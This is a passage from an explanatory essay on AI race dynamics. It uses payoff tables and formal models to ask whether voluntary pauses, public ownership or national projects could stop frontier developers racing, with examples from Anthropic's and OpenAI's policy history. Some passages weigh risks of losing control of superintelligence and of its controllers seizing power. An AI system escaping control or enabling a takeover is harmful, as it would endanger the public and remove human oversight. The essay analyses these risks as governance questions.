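Even if Congress granted the exemption, so that nobody could sue AI companies for pausing together, safety advocates would still expect the pause to fail, because each company would gain by breaking it. Some leaders of these companies have a similar worry. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

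### The arithmetic of a pause

Scores can show how much each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is worth to a developer, as well as how the developer ranks it. The numbers here are illustrative.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 for each | 0 for the developer, 5 for the rival |
| **Developer races** | 5 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

As in the earlier table, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 2 more if the rival pauses (5 instead of 3) and 1 more if the rival races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

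Trust does not help here, because a developer gains more by racing when it is certain its rival will pause than when it is certain its rival will race. Two developers with these payoffs will both race if each chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice. Real companies may not have these payoffs, and the assumption that they choose only once is especially doubtful, because AI companies release new models every few months and watch one another closely.

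Suppose instead that the two developers choose again every few months, and that each will race in every later round once it sees the other race. A developer that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in the first round, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating is worthwhile only if the developer values each round less than half as much as the one before. This threat of retaliation can hold ordinary cartels together for years. AI developers might be less patient if they thought one round could settle the contest.

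### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

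The risk of disaster depends only on the winning team's precautions. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward rivals, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

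The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety a little becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. These effects balance when

safety = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *μ* is the highest capability a team can have. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50% to 80%.

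If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its precautions depend on how close the next team is. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to set its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. The leader can raise its own safety level to its lead divided by the enmity before the runner-up finds that gamble worthwhile. With an enmity of 1, a leader 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, while one a full point ahead can be completely safe.

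The next table shows results from the model's formulas for teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
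| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many others. Keeping teams ignorant of every team's capability, including their own, is never more dangerous than giving them that information. However, if enmity is low and skill counts for little, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

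Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, whereas antitrust law assumes that the public is better off with more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also recommended building trust and considering agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium. Their model describes how teams behave without an agreement, so it cannot show that an agreement would fail.

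The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, in which each team chooses its precautions once and every precaution slows the team down. Real developers can keep selling the second-best AI model, and some safety work makes a product more useful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives all teams the same enmity and makes a disaster equally bad for all of them. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing why teams give up more by being cautious when a rival is close.

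### When rivals can cooperate

Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they do not usually abandon safety to get there. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. These pressures are weaker for AI companies. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and even its developer may not know. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

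The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, described safety as a collective action problem, in which the companies would all be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, the others do the same to keep up. They end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems. The researchers used "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable investment in safety. Companies can do that while competing hard in everything else, so it is much less demanding than a pause.

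They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to scores in the payoff table:

- High trust: each company thinks the other will probably cooperate.
- Shared upside: cooperating together is worth a lot (the 3).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much (the 0).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting its rival's restraint (the 5).
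- Shared downside: both do badly if neither cooperates (the 1).

A company should pause if it expects a higher score from pausing than from racing, given how likely it thinks the other is to pause. With the scores in the table, racing is better however likely that is. But those scores don't include the risk of a disaster that hurts both companies. Suppose each expects to lose 4 points whenever at least one of them races. If both pause, they still get 3 each. If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets −4. If both race, they get −3 each.

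A developer now does better by pausing if its rival pauses (3 rather than 1), but still does better by racing if its rival races (−3 rather than −4). It should therefore pause if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The fear of a shared disaster has removed the temptation to race against a rival that pauses, but each developer still needs to trust that the other will pause.

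A worse disaster would lower the trust each developer needs in order to pause, but pausing would still never be the better response to a rival that races, because the loss comes either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

Askell and colleagues think that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is, since real companies deal with one another repeatedly and can reward or punish each other. They add that very rapid progress could remove later chances to do so. They also note that the American nuclear industry's self-regulation scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, Responsible Care. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose serious penalties,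 in which case its self-regulation depended partly on the state.

### Three ways a private pact can fail

A company could cheat in secret by training a model in its own data centres and releasing nothing until it is far ahead. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. They call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

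Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. In the repeated version of the payoff table, where the rival notices cheating after one round, the pact holds if each developer values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheat gets 5 twice, and that minimum rises from 50% to 71%. If the rival takes five rounds, it rises to 87%.

Outsiders can also ruin a pact that every member keeps. A private agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and the longer they hold back, the easier it is for others to catch up. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced a new AI company four months later. Favaro and Clark worry that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Members who expected this might leave before any outsider overtook them. But newcomers need a great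 deal of money and computing power to reach the frontier, so a pact among today's leaders could hold for some time.

Even if nobody cheats and no outsider appears, a pact can collapse because its members cannot prove that they have stopped. A rival may be unable to tell an honest company from one that is hiding its work. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. The race ends by a definite point if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if that information arrives slowly enough, the firms may never stop, and disaster becomes certain.

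The economists then consider two firms that would each rather stop if the other did, but each suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, they are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can backfire, though. Each firm wants its rival to stop first, and it loses little by waiting if it can quickly confirm that the rival has stopped. So at moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened. Still faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

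### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 offer a partial test of these arguments. The company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still told the public that it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards had made the risk acceptable. That implied it would pause if it had to, whatever its competitors did.

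The company dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it did so because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's blunter explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

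Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened it to allow itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Many people had still taken the promise as binding, and some of them stopped trusting the company when the promise was dropped.

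Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic's own logic suggests it should campaign harder for regulation.

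Safety advocates can fairly cite this episode as evidence that promises a company makes alone are fragile. Anthropic feared having to pause while less careful rivals continued, and it withdrew its promise before that happened. But the episode is weaker evidence about joint restraint, because no agreement between companies broke down. Anthropic's explanation also comes from a company that gained commercial freedom from the change. Anthropic later clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

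In the June essay, Anthropic listed the conditions under which it expected to join a pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that it could stop immediately on its own, but thought this would mainly change which developer was in the lead.

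These conditions respond to the ways a pact can fail. Including every leading developer, in whatever country, would bring in most outsiders, while verification would address secret cheating and lack of proof. But the conditions would be hard to meet. Favaro and Clark observe that the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms control treaties took decades to build, and that AI may not allow so much time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". A company that sincerely wanted a safe pause would ask for conditions like these, but a company that never expected to have to stop might ask for them too.

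### The case for private restraint

AI companies sometimes follow one another in taking precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. Some developers also added filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's public models. None of these voluntary steps required a company to withhold a product while its rivals sold theirs. Williams and Freund also fear that competitors could use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

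Reputation and liability give companies selfish reasons to be careful. A developer whose model causes a serious accident may lose customers, pay damages and bring strict regulation on itself. In the payoff table, such losses would reduce the 5 that a lone racer gets. Askell and colleagues expect these incentives to work less well against catastrophes, because a court can punish a company only after the harm and only up to what the company can pay. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes. A smaller advantage gives companies less reason to cut corners.

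The economists who modelled the race to ruin also made the most thorough argument that companies could restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any government. Each firm can choose any speed, from a complete pause to the maximum, and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no danger.

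The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this by the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike in a race that began with capability and safety level. They compare it with two cutoffs:

- lower cutoff = (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)
- upper cutoff = (1 − *g*) × *α*

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* is how strongly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and *β* is how strongly they shrink with its rival's capability. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Between the cutoffs, they might race or slow down together, depending on what each expects. Above the upper cutoff, slowing down is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

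If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine-tenths of that speed. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off slowing down together, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and then races again. That small difference is enough to keep a firm racing if it expects its rival to race.

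Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a firm can hide a new model until release. At moderate levels of danger, the slowdown may then hold only if the delay before release is short enough, because a firm that cheats uses that time to build a lasting lead. They suggest that evaluators inside each company could help by revealing progress on unreleased models. This supports one part of Amodei's September plan, provided that rivals can trust the evaluators, which Karpf doubted.

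Transparency is useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms keep making choices. They can respond when they see a rival speed up, and the expectation of that response discourages cheating. Transparency is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* because teams choose their precautions only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only push them to take more risks.

Advocates are therefore wrong if they say that voluntary restraint must fail. Companies could restrain themselves if they feared disaster enough and could see one another's work. But the model has only two firms, no newcomers can enter, and both firms know exactly how dangerous racing is. Real executives disagree about the danger, and one who thinks disaster is unlikely may race even if everyone else is frightened. Racing also remains a possible outcome whenever firms can hide their progress, even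 at levels of danger where a joint slowdown would work.

A company with a large lead has more freedom to be cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, because no rival can profitably overtake it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a promise based on the same idea. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

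The company also promises that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are taking adequate precautions, it will match them, delaying if necessary. Safety advocates worry most about a close race against a careless rival. In that case, the company says it would strongly consider a pause, but it does not promise one.

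## Would public or nonprofit ownership end the race?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all answer to investors, and many critics on the left think this is why none of them will stop. These critics believe that the pursuit of profit and market share drives the race, and that a developer without shareholders would have little reason to join it. If they are right, safety advocates have misdiagnosed the problem, and governments could end the race by changing who owns the laboratories instead of limiting what every laboratory in the world may do.

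### The argument from profit

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give the argument an economic basis. They point out that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Its maker has only that long to earn the money back, and competing models perform so similarly that prices stay low. A company that paused for half a year might never recover what it spent on its last model.

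A public laboratory could absorb that loss, as governments absorb the cost of space probes. Schneier and Sanders think it could also ration training by its costs and benefits to the public, whereas private companies repeat one another's enormous training runs to excite investors.

Recent history gives their argument some support. OpenAI's founders, and later Anthropic's, started their labs because they feared what companies such as Google would do with AI. Both labs then became giant companies themselves. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the fault lies in "the system", not the people. If so, neither better executives nor a pact between the current ones would help.

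Safety advocates can accept nearly all of this and still reject the remedy. They see investors as one of several sources of pressure, so the dispute is about how much pressure would remain without shareholders.

### Proposals for public ownership

The most detailed American proposal comes from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, not Schneier's co-author of the same surname. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill to give the public a half share of the country's leading AI companies. Companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that the rate would be 50% and that any company that later reached the threshold would also owe the tax. The senator expects the fund to be worth about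 $7 trillion.

He wants the government to use its voting shares and board seats at each company to block harmful decisions. Seven commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The fund would pay out 5% of its value every year, partly in direct payments to Americans.

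Those payments would give voters a stake in rapid progress. The senator estimates that they would total $350 billion a year. If a slowdown cut the value of the shares by a fifth, Americans would lose $70 billion a year. The dividend would shrink even though, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell.

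*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) makes a similar objection to the senator's plan. Sanders and Schneier argue that a state that owns AI shares has a reason to relax regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it suits the task. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies, and they argue that this has made the Norwegian government more reluctant to act on the climate without making the companies any greener. They would rather tax AI companies and create an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run their own models.

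Switzerland already has a publicly owned model, Apertus, which public servants and university researchers built on public supercomputers. Sanders and Schneier admit that it does not seriously compete with the best American models on performance, though they rate it far higher for transparency. Apertus is a useful example for the left because its public owners have not felt compelled to race for the most capable model. But it has not slowed anyone else. A public option is meant to give private companies a competitor whose standards they must match, not to slow them down.

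By August, Schneier and Sanders had gone further, proposing that the US government turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors decide the companies are worthless. Scientists would develop models in something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. This would avoid the problem they saw in the senator's fund, because the agencies would have no share price to protect. But the proposal depends on a market collapse, and they accept that other private laboratories might survive.

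They also want the new agencies to make AI useful and to give up the "fanciful" goal of replacing people with artificial general intelligence. Safety advocates think that goal may be achievable. If it isn't, winning the race would bring no decisive advantage, and a government could lose it with little harm. So the two sides disagree about ownership partly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

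Interest in public ownership extends beyond the left. In March 2026 Sam Altman said he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that President Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies that June, and that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against nationalization and called the senator's proposal a "stupidity tax". Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favourable policies in return.

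### How ownership changes the payoffs

In the earlier payoff table for a pause, a developer that races alone gets 5, and for a company much of that is profit. Suppose public owners value racing alone at only 2.5 and the other scores stay the same. Two publicly owned developers would then face these scores, which are again illustrative.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 for each | 0 for the developer, 2.5 for the rival |
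| **Developer races** | 2.5 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

If its rival pauses, a developer now gets 3 by pausing and 2.5 by racing, so neither developer has a reason to break a mutual pause. But if its rival races, a developer still gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. It should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too. Public owners who wanted to pause would therefore still need some assurance that the others would do the same.

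The change also has to apply to both developers. If only one becomes public, the other still values winning alone at 5 and races whatever the public one does. The public developer can foresee this, so it races too. If OpenAI and Anthropic became government agencies, they would still compete with Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. They would also compete with Chinese developers, who are only a few months behind, according to Schneier and Sanders.

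Defenders of public ownership could reply that it also makes losing the race less damaging. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, while a public laboratory can keep its budget. If pausing alone were worth 1.5 to a public owner instead of 0, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and two such owners would both pause without a treaty. This is plausible if falling behind means only having a worse chatbot, which the Swiss apparently accept. It is much less plausible if the owner is a government that thinks its rival could turn AI into a weapon or cause a disaster that crossed borders.

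Shared ownership could also give an owner a reason to prefer a pause. If Senator Sanders's fund held half of both companies in the original table, its shares would be worth 3 when both paused, 2.5 when one raced alone and 1 when both raced. The fund would want both to pause, because it gains nothing when one of its companies takes business from the other. But it would not fully control the companies, and its duty to promote fair competition might stop it from arranging a pause. It would also own no part of a Chinese developer.

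Ownership can change how much a developer wants to win and how much it fears losing, and either change can be decisive. Safety advocates therefore go too far if they say the pressure to race does not depend on who owns the developer. They need only the weaker claim that a change of ownership will not end the race while some developers are not covered by the change or have other reasons to fear losing.

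### OpenAI's path from charity to stock market

OpenAI was an early attempt to keep investors out. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would benefit all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the final stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

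No developer had promised more directly to leave the race. In the terms of the *Racing to the Precipice* model, OpenAI promised to have no enmity toward a careful rival. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough, and the promise did not cover races against careless rivals, which safety advocates fear most. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society, which gave it a reason to keep up.

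By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to develop frontier models, according to Lawfare. So they created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors, and kept it under the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but the company could not function without its staff and capital.

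In December 2024, OpenAI said in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined. Investors supplying that much money wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission and the interests of others besides its shareholders. OpenAI's chair welcomed the nonprofit's "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

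After the restructuring, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation still appoints every director and can replace them at any time. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) said the company had few other places to find the capital it needed.

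OpenAI's promise to step aside formally remains in force, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the company to adopt its old charter as a condition of the restructuring. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not mention the promise (Euronews, 2026), and the company had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). In its *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI whether it was still committed to the promise and how it would carry it out.

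Nonprofit control has still made some difference. The attorneys general also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board, which an ordinary company would not have, can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance.

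It is less clear how independently the committee can act. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI has not disclosed what part, if any, the committee played in the decisions that led to the intrusion into Hugging Face.

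OpenAI's history fits the account critics on the left could give, that investors captured a charity, as well as the one safety advocates could give, that competition forced the charity to seek investors. Competition made it more expensive to stay at the frontier, and the investors who could fund that set conditions. But OpenAI's leaders chose to stay at the frontier, and some of them stood to gain from the change, so their claim that they had no alternative deserves some scepticism.

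OpenAI's history is good evidence that a nonprofit cannot easily stay at the frontier without becoming more like a company. It has little bearing on a taxpayer-funded laboratory, which would not need money from investors.

### Governments in a race

The nuclear arms race is the best-known case in which governments developed a dangerous technology themselves. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Soviet Union used spies inside the project to speed up its own work and tested a bomb in 1949. Both governments then built hydrogen bombs, and by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them.

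The Soviet Union competed in the Cold War arms race even though it had no shareholders. Private business had some influence on the American side. President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the power of the "military-industrial complex", the alliance between the armed forces and arms manufacturers.

The nuclear case also complicates the advocates' view that rivals create the pressure. By late 1944, it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else carried on. The project had other purposes by then, including defeating Japan. A government project may continue at full speed after the rival that justified it has dropped out.

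In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine such a project for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. They accept two assumptions behind it: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and put their own survival first. But they argue that these same assumptions make the project extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

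A decisive advantage over China would have to include the power to defeat its nuclear deterrent. China would therefore have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, perhaps by attacking data centres or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see few ways around this:

- China might not understand what the project could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
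- The United States might hide the project. But data centres, energy use and supply chains on that scale are difficult to conceal.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

The United States also gains no lasting lead if China can steal the research, and if China can't steal it, China has more reason to attack.

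A government that understood the dangers might still race, even with no investors or profits to consider. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

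Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that governments can avoid the race, because each would prefer mutual restraint. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. They call this a trust dilemma. The table has the same structure as the one for two public owners, but here restraint becomes the better choice once a state sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back. The threshold is that low because they assume mutual restraint is worth five times as much as winning alone. A president who thought superintelligence was easy to control would not accept that assumption. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

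The agencies that Schneier and Sanders propose would work openly and would not pursue AGI, so they would be much less threatening than a secret military project. But a foreign government might not believe this about an agency that employed the country's best AI researchers and ran its largest data centres. Public ownership intended to reduce domestic competition could therefore make the danger look greater to other countries.

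### Whether states race for their companies

Critics on the left can reply that governments race because companies want them to. Recent American policy offers some evidence for this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate. They add that much of the lobbying for this view comes from the technology industry. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, has called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals.

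Rendall and colleagues find that China's government, by contrast, is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this evidence, the two governments are not in an arms race like the nuclear one, but American companies are helping to persuade their own government that they are.

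Rendall and colleagues oppose racing and can judge only what China does openly, so their reading of China may be too reassuring. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that it already is. The United States has not raced consistently either. It has allowed the chip designer Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so in that case a company's commercial interest helped the supposed rival.

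So companies plausibly encourage the American government to race. Whether public ownership would stop this depends on its form. An agency without sales targets would have less to gain from exaggerating a foreign threat, though it might still do so to protect its budget. With a wealth fund, the government itself would benefit from higher AI profits, which could strengthen the motive that the left wants to remove. Neither form would settle what a government should do if a foreign rival really were racing.

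### One national laboratory in place of several

Public ownership could also combine several competitors into one. An agency that owned every American frontier laboratory could order them all to pause, and there would be no agreement between rivals for a subscriber to challenge in court. It could put its best researchers on safety without worrying that another American developer would overtake it.

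Mergers usually reduce the danger in the *Racing to the Precipice* model, but merging developers into national projects might reduce it only slightly. In the earlier results for developers who know one another's capabilities, going from five developers to two cuts the chance of disaster from 45% to 23% if enmity stays at 0.5. But if the remaining two are an American and a Chinese national project, each may think the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity would then rise to 1, and the chance of disaster would be 42%, almost as high as with the original five developers.

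A merged project might gain a longer lead, which it could use to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 when he urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let this happen. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, so it might not use a longer lead for safety even if it had one.

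Supporters of public ownership place more hope in democratic control. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that political oversight and public participation could in principle make AI serve the public better than an unregulated market would. Voters can remove a government that takes reckless risks, which is an advantage over control by a corporate board. But voters may also punish a government that lets another country win, and people abroad who share the danger have no vote.

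Secrecy would weaken this control further. Only a few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for. Katzke and Futerman expect a race for superintelligence to be similarly fast and secret, which would leave the public little chance to influence it. Schneier and Sanders want open models and close supervision by Congress, but a government that thought it was in a military race would face strong pressure to abandon both.

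Katzke and Futerman see an even greater danger in success. If superintelligence gave a country a decisive advantage over other armies, it would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over everyone else in that country. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of those few people. Several competing companies might at least limit one another's power. A single laboratory would also be an easier target for a foreign attack.

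A government that owned the only laboratory would also have to regulate itself. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it neglected safety, and Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies. Public ownership of AI would need a similar separation, with a regulator strong enough to stop the government's own project.

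Even a well-supervised national project would still have foreign rivals, but an international one might not. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous atomic activities everywhere. Rendall and colleagues note that some people have suggested a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research. If every major power shared in the only project, none would need to race another. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have required it to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Common ownership of AI would likewise require governments to agree on limits and check that nobody was running a secret project.

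## What do PauseAI and its allies want governments to agree?

PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that stops anyone from training the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. The same limits would apply whether a company, a charity or a ministry owned the laboratory, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required common ownership. Other campaigners and legislators would set different limits, which affects how well each proposal answers the cartel charge.

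### A campaign aimed at governments

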